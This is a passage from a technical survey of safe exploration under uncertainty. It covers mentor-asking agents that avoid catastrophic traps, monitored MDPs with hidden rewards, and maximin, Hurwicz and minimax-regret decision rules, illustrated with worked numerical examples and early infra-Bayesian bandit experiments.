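This assumption alone is not enough. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that if the number of questions grows more slowly than $T$, the agent can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe in an environment where its mentor would certainly avoid one. For example, suppose the inputs between 0 and 1 are split into 10,000 equal sections, and a separate coin toss for each section decides which of two actions is perfectly safe there. With $L = 1$, the other action can have a risk of 0.00005 in the middle of the section and 0.000025 on average. Over a million rounds with random inputs, an agent that asks 1,000 questions learns the safe action in at most a tenth of the sections and guesses wrong in about half of the rest. If catastrophes did not end the process, the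 agent would cause about 11 on average, and its chance of avoiding them all is less than 1 in 70,000.

The mentor's policy must therefore be simple enough to learn. The positive result assumes that it belongs to a known class with finite Littlestone dimension, which is the smallest number of mistakes that a learner can guarantee if it sees the right answer after every round. A weaker condition, finite VC dimension, is enough if the inputs are random and not too concentrated. (The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the policies in the class produce every possible pattern of two actions.)

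The algorithm uses an ordinary online learner to predict the mentor's action. It asks for help unless the mentor has already given that action as the answer for an input close enough to the current one. The learner limits the number of mistakes, and the distance test limits the harm from each one.

The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the method to an agent that must also earn a high reward, in Markov decision processes with traps, infinitely many states and no resets. Regret is the total reward the mentor would have earned from the same starting state minus the agent's total reward, so it includes all the reward lost after falling into a trap. With one-dimensional states and $T = 10^8$, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent makes about $T^{1/4} = 100$ mistakes. The distance threshold is $T^{-1/2}$, so each mistake adds at most about 0.0001 to the chance of a catastrophe,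 and all 100 together add at most about 0.01. Since a catastrophe can lose at most the whole reward, the regret is at most about 1 percent of the maximum reward.

In $n$ dimensions, both the regret and the number of questions grow like

$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}.$$

For ten dimensions the exponent is $21/22$, and the agent must take $10^{44}$ steps before it has asked questions on fewer than 1 percent of them. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest giving the agent some initial data, so that its questions need not cover the whole space. They also note that the agent must measure distances between states perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations.

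This approach assumes realizability for the mentor instead of the environment. The class has to contain the mentor's policy, but the agent needs no hypothesis that describes the environment. However, the guarantee depends on how well the mentor performs. Plaut and colleagues prove only that their agent does nearly as well as its mentor, whereas Kosoy's agent approaches the best achievable reward even if its advisor rarely acts optimally.

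When no mentor is available, a harmless action can sometimes take the mentor's place. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Sarah Liaw and Plaut assume that abstaining always earns 0, that the reward for acting changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between inputs, and that acting is worthwhile at one familiar input. The agent can then explore cautiously outwards from that input. But suppose that all $T$ inputs are at distance $T$ from it. Acting might earn 1 every time, or it might earn $1 - LT$ every time. With $L = 1$ and $T = 10{,}000$, acting once could lose 9,999, and never acting could forgo 10,000. Abstaining doesn't reveal which case holds, so the agent faces the two-world problem again.

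### Facts that never appear in the data

An agent would discover a trap by falling into it, but some facts about its environment are undetectable whatever it does. Appel and Kosoy rule out hidden rewards by assuming the agent can calculate its reward from its action and observation. Research on monitored Markov decision processes drops this assumption. The agent still receives every reward, but it sees only those that a monitor reports. In an example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), the agent can switch the monitor on by pushing a button, but is penalized while the monitor is on. The best policy is to go straight to the rewarding cell with the monitor off, but the agent has to push the button to discover this.

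*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls a problem solvable if at least one policy is optimal under every reward function that the agent cannot tell apart from the true one, and unsolvable otherwise. It calls the problem hopeless if every policy is optimal under at least one of those reward functions, which happens when the agent can never observe any reward.

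Suppose that a familiar action gives a reward of 0.4 per step, and another gives a fixed reward $h$ between 0 and 1 that no monitor ever reports. The observations are the same for every value of $h$, so even after a million steps $h$ could be anything from 0 to 1. Gaps in an offline dataset have the same effect, but better records could fill them.

*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) defines the cautious solution as the best policy when every reward the agent can never observe takes its lowest possible value. In the example, the cautious agent takes the familiar action forever. If $h$ is 0.9, it loses 0.5 at every step and never finds out. The paper treats a problem as unsolvable if even one reward is never observable, which is too strict under the definition above. If $h$ could be at most 0.3, the familiar action would be best whatever the value of $h$,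 so the agent would not need to observe it.

A prior over $h$ can remove the agent's pessimism, but the agent still doesn't know $h$. With a uniform prior, it estimates the unfamiliar action's value at 0.5 and takes that action forever. If $h$ is 0.1, the agent loses 0.3 at every step, and no observation will correct it.

An outside signal can correct either agent, but a pessimistic agent may refuse to give up reward for one. Suppose the agent can push a button that reveals $h$ but reduces its total reward by 5. If one set contains every value of $h$, the worst case after pushing is that $h$ is 0, which leaves the agent with $0.4T - 5$. It can guarantee $0.4T$ without pushing, so a maximin planner never pushes the button, however large $T$ is. Now suppose the agent has a separate model for each floor on $h$ and must have low regret against all of them. Always taking the familiar action gives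 it a regret of $0.5T$ against the model with a floor of 0.9 if $h$ is 0.9, and always taking the unfamiliar one gives it a regret of $0.4T$ against the model with no floor if $h$ is 0. Only pushing the button keeps both regrets small. Anything the agent could learn from a signal should therefore be represented as a difference between models, not as variation within a single set.

*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* also cites a proof that an agent can converge to an optimal policy if it would observe every reward infinitely often by exploring forever. An agent cannot explore forever in an environment with traps, but a mentor can again supply the missing information. Plaut and colleagues' agent never observes a reward, and a single run of the algorithm satisfies its regret bound for every reward function at once. But if the mentor cannot see $h$ either and always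 takes the familiar action, the agent will learn to do the same, with no regret by this measure.

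## Is the worst case the right thing to plan for?

Most of the methods so far use some form of the maximin rule, which chooses the policy with the highest lower expectation. An agent can apply this rule correctly and still never give up 5 units of reward to uncover a hidden reward, however long it would have to use the answer. But a credal set doesn't determine which decision rule to use. Without assigning probabilities, an agent can also plan for the best case, for a compromise between the best and worst cases, or for the smallest possible regret.

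### Preferences that lead to maximin

The classic argument for maximin comes from economics. Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1986 working paper, published in a journal in 1989) shows which preferences make an agent behave as if it were maximizing its minimum expected utility over a set of distributions. Its motivating example is a version of Ellsberg's problem with two urns of 100 balls each. Urn A holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and urn B holds red and black balls in unknown proportion. Subjects don't care which colour they bet on, but they would rather bet on urn A than on urn B. No single distribution fits these choices, because both colours in urn B would need a probability below one half.

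The options in the theory are acts. An act gives the agent a lottery with known odds in each state of the world. Mixing two acts half and half gives it, in every state, an even chance of either lottery. The theorem makes six assumptions:

- The agent can rank any two acts, and its rankings are transitive.
- If $f$ is better than $g$ and $g$ is better than $h$, then some mixture of $f$ and $h$ is better than $g$, and another is worse.
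- An act that is at least as good as another in every state is at least as good overall.
- The agent is not indifferent between all acts.
- Mixing two acts in the same proportion with a constant act, which gives the same lottery in every state, never changes which of them the agent prefers. This is certainty independence.
- If the agent is indifferent between two acts, any mixture of them is at least as good as either. This is uncertainty aversion.

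The first four are common in decision theory. The usual independence axiom says that mixing two acts with the same third act never changes which one an agent prefers. Certainty independence weakens this by requiring it only when the third act is constant. Suppose an agent values a dollar bet on either colour in urn B at 40 cents, and each bet is then mixed half and half with the bet on black. The bet on red becomes an even chance of holding either colour, which wins half the time whatever the urn contains, while the bet on black stays the same. The agent was indifferent between the two bets but now prefers the mixture of red and black. The usual axiom forbids this change, but certainty independence allows it because a bet on black is not a constant act.

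The proof assigns each act a value, equal to the utility of a constant act that the agent finds just as good. Let $a$ and $b$ list the utilities of two acts in each state, and let $I$ be the value. The axioms imply that

$$I(\lambda a + c) = \lambda I(a) + c, \qquad I(a+b) \ge I(a) + I(b)$$

for any constant $c$ and any $\lambda \ge 0$. The equation comes mainly from certainty independence, and the inequality also needs uncertainty aversion.

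For urn B, the equation is almost enough by itself to imply the worst-case rule. Let an act pay $x$ if the ball is black and $y$ if it is red. If $x$ is at least $y$, the act amounts to $y$ for certain plus $x-y$ bets on black, so its value is $y + 0.4(x-y)$, or $0.4x + 0.6y$. If $y$ is larger, the value is $0.6x + 0.4y$. Either way, the value is the smaller of these two expressions, which is the lowest expected payoff when the probability of black can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6.

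An agent that valued each bet at 60 cents would get the larger expression instead, and would therefore maximize the best case over the same range. Uncertainty aversion rules out this agent because an even mixture of the two bets is worth 50 cents, which is less than the agent's value for either bet alone.

With more states, Gilboa and Schmeidler use a separation theorem, as Kosoy's forecasting proof does. For each act with a positive value, they find a probability distribution under which the expected utility of that act equals its value and no other act's expected utility is below its own value. Let $C$ be the smallest closed convex set that contains all these distributions. Then

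$$I(a) = \min_{P \in C} \mathbb{E}_P[a],$$

and certainty independence extends the formula to the remaining acts.

The theorem is a weaker argument for pessimism than it first appears, because it assumes that the agent dislikes uncertainty. It gives someone who doesn't share that dislike no reason to be pessimistic. The set $C$ also comes from the agent's preferences, so it reflects caution as well as information. Urn B may hold any number of black balls from 0 to 100, but the agent in the example behaves as if the number were between 40 and 60. Gilboa and Schmeidler also suggest reading $C$ as the known set of possible distributions in a statistical problem, which would support the statistician Abraham Wald's minimax rule. That reading requires the further assumption that the agent should be cautious about every distribution in the known set.

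### Hurwicz and Savage

Leonid Hurwicz's rule makes the degree of pessimism explicit. It values an option at

$$w \times \text{worst expected reward} + (1-w) \times \text{best expected reward},$$

where the agent chooses the weight $w$ between 0 and 1. Leonard Savage's minimax regret rule compares each option with the best one available under each distribution. The agent picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest:

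$$\min_{a}\ \max_{P \in C}\ \left( \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_P[r(a')] - \mathbb{E}_P[r(a)] \right).$$

Take again the familiar action that earns 0.4 and the unfamiliar one that earns a hidden reward $h$ between 0 and 1.

| Rule | Familiar action | Unfamiliar action | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin (guaranteed reward) | 0.4 | 0 | Familiar |
| Hurwicz with $w = 0.5$ (weighted reward) | 0.4 | 0.5 | Unfamiliar |
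| Savage (largest regret) | 0.6 | 0.4 | Unfamiliar |

Hurwicz's rule can account for the bets on urn B. With $w = 0.6$ and every composition possible, a bet on either colour is worth 40 cents. But with a third colour, the rule conflicts with uncertainty aversion for every $w$ below 1. At $w = 0.6$, a dollar bet on either red or black is still worth 40 cents. Betting half a dollar on each pays 50 cents at best and nothing at worst, so it is worth only 20 cents, and the agent would refuse to hedge even though it gives most of the weight to the worst case.

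Some early evidence suggests that a learning agent can be too pessimistic. Chris Gaskett found in 2003 that extreme pessimism did harm in reinforcement learning. Cohen and Hutter's $\beta$ also adjusts pessimism, but it changes which models the agent considers and keeps the worst-case rule.

Under Savage's rule, the agent has a reason to learn. If the agent may randomize, its best choice without further information is to take the unfamiliar action with probability 0.6, which limits the expected regret to 0.24 per step. Pushing the button that reveals $h$ adds a regret of 5 once and leaves no other regret. The agent therefore pushes the button if at least 21 steps remain.

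Kosoy's early "Bayes-Savage" agents used minimax regret with incomplete models. Suppose each arm of a slot machine has a fixed but unknown distribution of rewards, and the agent puts all such distributions into one set. No policy can guarantee more than the lowest possible reward, so maximin gives no guidance, even after an arm has given high rewards many times. Minimax regret leads the agent to explore and then favour the better arms. However, reapplying the rule after each observation can contradict the original plan, so a Bayes-Savage agent has to fix its whole policy in advance. Kosoy's later theory uses the worst case within each law and regret to compare performance across laws.

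A drawback of minimax regret is that an option the agent rejects can affect its choice between the others. If the example had a third action that earns $1-h$, the unfamiliar action would fall short of the best action by 1 when $h$ is 0. The largest regrets would be 0.6 for the familiar action and 1 for each of the others, so an agent that doesn't randomize would switch from the unfamiliar action to the familiar one. Gilboa and Schmeidler's agent has a single ranking of acts, so new options can't reverse its existing preferences.

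Mathematically, the two rules are close relatives. Let $V^*(P)$ be the best expected reward available under $P$. Minimizing the largest regret is the same as maximizing

$$\min_{P \in C} \big( \mathbb{E}_P[r(a)] + 1 - V^*(P) \big).$$

This is maximin over a set of affine measures, each with a scale of 1 and an offset of $1 - V^*(P)$. The offsets depend on the reward function and the available actions, so a new option can change the choice.

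### A danger that is always possible

A common complaint about maximin is that some disaster is always possible, so the agent would plan only for that. In Appel's example, a meteor might kill a gambler at any moment. The reply was to put the meteor in a separate law with a small weight. How well this works depends on what the gambler can still do if the meteor is coming.

Suppose the gambler can expect 0.6 from the machines on an ordinary day. Phoning home would reduce that by $c$. If the meteor comes, a gambler who has phoned gets 0.1 and one who hasn't gets 0. The highest price at which the gambler phones depends on how it handles the meteor:

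| Treatment of the meteor | Phones home if $c$ is below |
|---|---|
| One set with ordinary days, maximin | 0.6 |
| One set with ordinary days, minimax regret | 0.1 |
| Separate law with a weight of 0.05 | 0.005 |

The complaint is therefore justified for a maximin agent that puts everything in one set, because it would sacrifice almost all its winnings for a consolation worth 0.1. Separate laws give a sensible answer, but only because the agent has a weight for the meteor law. If it had no basis for choosing between a weight of 0.05 and one of 0.5, the most it would give up for the consolation could be 0.005 or 0.1. With separate laws, the agent uses an ordinary weight for whether the meteor will come, and keeps Knightian uncertainty only for what happens if the meteor law applies.

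### Does ignorance justify pessimism?

Someone can accept credal sets and still see no reason to expect the worst. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) raise this point in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* about AIXI, the idealized agent that plans with the Solomonoff prior. Some of the programs in that prior stop producing output, and no algorithm can identify them all in advance. The probabilities of the possible next observations can therefore add up to less than 1. Earlier work treated the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter propose treating it as ignorance, since a program that stops may have no further prediction to make.

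On their reading, the incomplete probabilities $\nu$ define a credal set, which contains every full distribution that gives each event at least the probability $\nu$ does. For a reward $f$ that is never negative, they use the Choquet integral

$$\int_0^{\infty} \nu(f \ge b)\, db.$$

At each level $b$, the integral counts only the probability that is certain to yield at least $b$. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 2 with probability 0.5, the other 0.5 is missing, and every possible reward is 1 or 2. Then $\nu(f \ge b)$ is 1 up to $b = 1$ and 0.5 from $b = 1$ to $b = 2$, so the integral is 1.5. This is the lowest expected reward over the credal set, reached when all the missing probability goes to a reward of 1.

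If rewards are never negative and can be 0, this calculation gives AIXI's usual value, because the worst that can follow a program's last output is a reward of 0 forever, which is worth the same as death. So standard AIXI already treats the probability its programs leave unassigned as a maximin agent would.

The two readings separate when the lowest possible reward is above 0. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 always earns 1. Action 2 earns 2, but each time the agent takes it there is a probability of one half that the environment's output ends before the reward arrives. The reward at step $t$ counts for $2^{-t}$. The value of taking the same action forever depends on what the missing probability means:

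| Interpretation of the missing probability | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, with no further reward | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, planning for the worst case | 1 | 4/3 |
| Ignorance, rescaling the predictions that remain | 1 | 2 |

An agent that expects death takes action 1. A pessimist about the unknown takes action 2, because the worst reward it considers possible is 1, and action 2 can only add to that. The last row uses Solomonoff's normalization, which roughly means ignoring programs that have stopped and rescaling the other programs' predictions to sum to 1.

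Wyeth and Hutter conclude that treating the missing probability as imprecise does not in itself justify pessimism, and that one might look for a well-founded normalization instead. They do find one technical advantage of the worst case. Under some conditions on the utility function, a program can approximate the pessimistic value ever more closely from below. This can fail if the agent assigns other utilities to histories that end. The advantage is one of convenience, and they note that it doesn't directly improve the known results on approximating AIXI.

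Kosoy's main defence of planning for the worst case is that her reward guarantees depend on it. An agent that plans for the best case has no such guarantee. It would take the unfamiliar action because $h$ might be 1, and could end up with 0. Hurwicz's rule has the same weakness whenever it gives the best case enough weight to change the choice.

This defence seems right for a designer who wants a guaranteed minimum performance, and it doesn't require believing that the worst will happen. It is weaker for a designer who cares about typical performance. But typical performance has to mean an average over some distribution of environments, and a designer who can specify that distribution has a prior. A designer who has no prior and rejects pessimism still needs another rule, such as Hurwicz's or Savage's, with the drawbacks described above.

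### How much a cautious agent learns

Caution can also stop an agent from learning. Suppose exactly one of two hypotheses is true, and the agent's credal set allows the first to have any probability from 0 to 1. The agent then makes an observation that is a thousand times more probable under the first hypothesis than under the second. If it conditions every distribution in the set on that observation, the range is still 0 to 1, because priors of 0 and 1 don't change and every posterior in between comes from some prior in the set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this belief inertia.

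The statistician Peter Walley accepted the result as appropriate for complete ignorance and pointed out that learning is possible with a slightly narrower set. For example, the same observation changes an initial range of 0.01–0.99 to 0.91–0.99999. Another proposal is to drop the distributions that gave the observation a very low probability.

Learning can even widen a range of probabilities, which is known as dilation. In an example by the philosopher Roger White, an agent has no idea whether a statement is true. Someone who does know writes the statement on one side of a fair coin and its negation on the other, putting the true one on the heads side. He covers the coin's markings so that the agent can't tell which side is heads, then tosses it. If the statement lands face up, the coin has landed heads exactly if the statement is true, so the agent's probability for heads goes from one half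 to a range from 0 to 1. The same happens if the negation lands face up.

A cautious agent that conditions each distribution would value a dollar bet on heads at 50 cents before the toss and at nothing after it, whichever side it saw, so it would pay not to look. An infra-Bayesian that planned to keep the bet either way still values it at 50 cents after looking, because its update includes what the bet would have earned if the other side had landed face up.

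*Learning Against Nature* (Che, Li and Luo, 2026) measures how much caution slows learning when the quality of the data is unknown. A decision-maker wants to know which of two equally likely states is true. She sees $n$ signals, each pointing to the true state with the same probability $\pi$. She knows only that $\pi$ is between 0.5, where signals are worthless, and 1, where they are perfect. Under maximin, she would plan for worthless signals and ignore the data. Che and colleagues therefore use minimax regret, where regret is the expected squared difference between her belief and that of an observer who knows $\pi$.

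After one signal, her best rule is to give the state it favours a probability of 0.75. This is halfway between 0.5, which would be right if signals were worthless, and 1, which would be right if they were perfect. After two signals that agree, the probability rises only to about 0.79.

More data don't remove her worst-case regret, because the hardest value of $\pi$ moves towards 0.5 as the sample grows. With 10,000 signals, the number for either state has a standard deviation of about 50. A $\pi$ of 0.505 shifts the expected number by only 50, so the signals are informative but hard to distinguish from noise. In general, the gap between the hardest $\pi$ and 0.5 shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, the same rate as the noise in the fraction of signals for either state, so the problem stays difficult.

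If the true $\pi$ is fixed and above 0.5, the decision-maker eventually learns the state. Her error shrinks like $e^{-C\sqrt{n}}$ for some constant $C$, whereas the error of an observer who knows $\pi$ shrinks exponentially in $n$. In large samples, she therefore always draws weaker conclusions than the data justify.

She also has to choose her rule for every possible sample before she sees one. Che and colleagues note that if she picked a worst-case $\pi$ separately for each sample, her worst-case regret would not fall as the sample grew.

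These results support the objection to maximin over a single broad set. They are less of a problem for the robust bandit methods, which put different possible facts into separate models and learn at close to classical rates. However, those methods cannot learn to distinguish between possibilities that fall within the same model.

### The first experiments

The first implementation of an infra-Bayesian learner, by Aryal and colleagues, lets a user combine hypotheses with weights, as a Bayesian would, or without weights, in which case the agent plans for the worst of them. Their paper, accepted at a 2026 workshop, covers problems without states, such as slot machines with two arms. The program stores only the corner points of each set of affine measures, because only these are needed to find a minimum. Updating is linear and creates no new corners.

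As a check, they gave the agent a single affine measure, which left it no worst case to consider. Its choices and regret then matched those of a Bayesian agent exactly on four two-armed bandits.

In the next experiment, the first arm's probability of giving a reward of 1 can be anything from 0.3 to 0.7 in each round, and the second arm's anything from 0.4 to 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.4 per round. Its regret is at most 0.3 per round, compared with 0.5 for an agent that always pulls the first arm. The Bayesian agents each had a prior concentrated on a single corner of the allowed region, and some of these priors favour the first arm. As Aryal and colleagues acknowledge, a uniform prior would favour the second arm. Hurwicz's rule with any weight and Savage's rule would also favour it, since it has both the higher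 minimum and the lower maximum regret. The experiment shows that a badly chosen prior can do harm, but because these rivals to maximin choose the same arm, it can't show that maximin is better.

The main test is a trap bandit. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of giving a reward of −1000. The infra-Bayesian agent has ordinary probabilities for which arm is which but none for whether the world is risky. The Bayesian agents have a prior for both.

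| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Bayesian's prior for a risky world | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

A Bayesian agent that used Thompson sampling, acting on a hypothesis drawn at random from the posterior, did little better with the wrong prior. It had a catastrophe in 64.5 percent of runs.

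The regrets are consistent with runs of 100 rounds and a 1 percent chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped arm. With these numbers, a median regret of 609.6 corresponds to about 64 pulls of that arm. The misinformed Bayesian mostly keeps pulling it until the first catastrophe proves that the world is risky, which is too late to avoid the loss.

The prior had to be very wrong to cause this. If the agent gives a risky world a probability of $\alpha$, the higher-reward arm has an expected reward of $0.7 - 10\alpha$ per pull, and the other arm has 0.3. A greedy Bayesian that knows which arm is the higher-reward one therefore avoids it whenever $\alpha$ is above 4 percent. A Bayesian that did not know how common risky worlds were and started from even odds would also have been cautious. The infra-Bayesian agent has the advantage of not needing a probability for risky worlds, but in mostly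 safe worlds its median regret is about 100 times that of a Bayesian with the right prior.

Aryal and colleagues also tested a version of Newcomb's problem with 1 dollar in the transparent box and 10 in the opaque one. The agent took only the opaque box when the predictor's accuracy was above 55 percent and both boxes when it was below, which is optimal. It knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so this tested its decision rule without any learning.

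The implementation handles only finite outcomes and small sets of hypotheses, and its regret grows linearly with time. In a safe world, the agent gives up 0.4 in reward in nearly every round indefinitely, because no amount of good experience changes its worst case. Over 100 rounds, that loss may be acceptable in exchange for safety, but over a million rounds it adds up to about 400,000. An agent with separate models for safe and risky worlds could test the higher-reward arm until it had a catastrophe or went long enough without one. In a risky world, it would lose about 960 in reward on average during that test.
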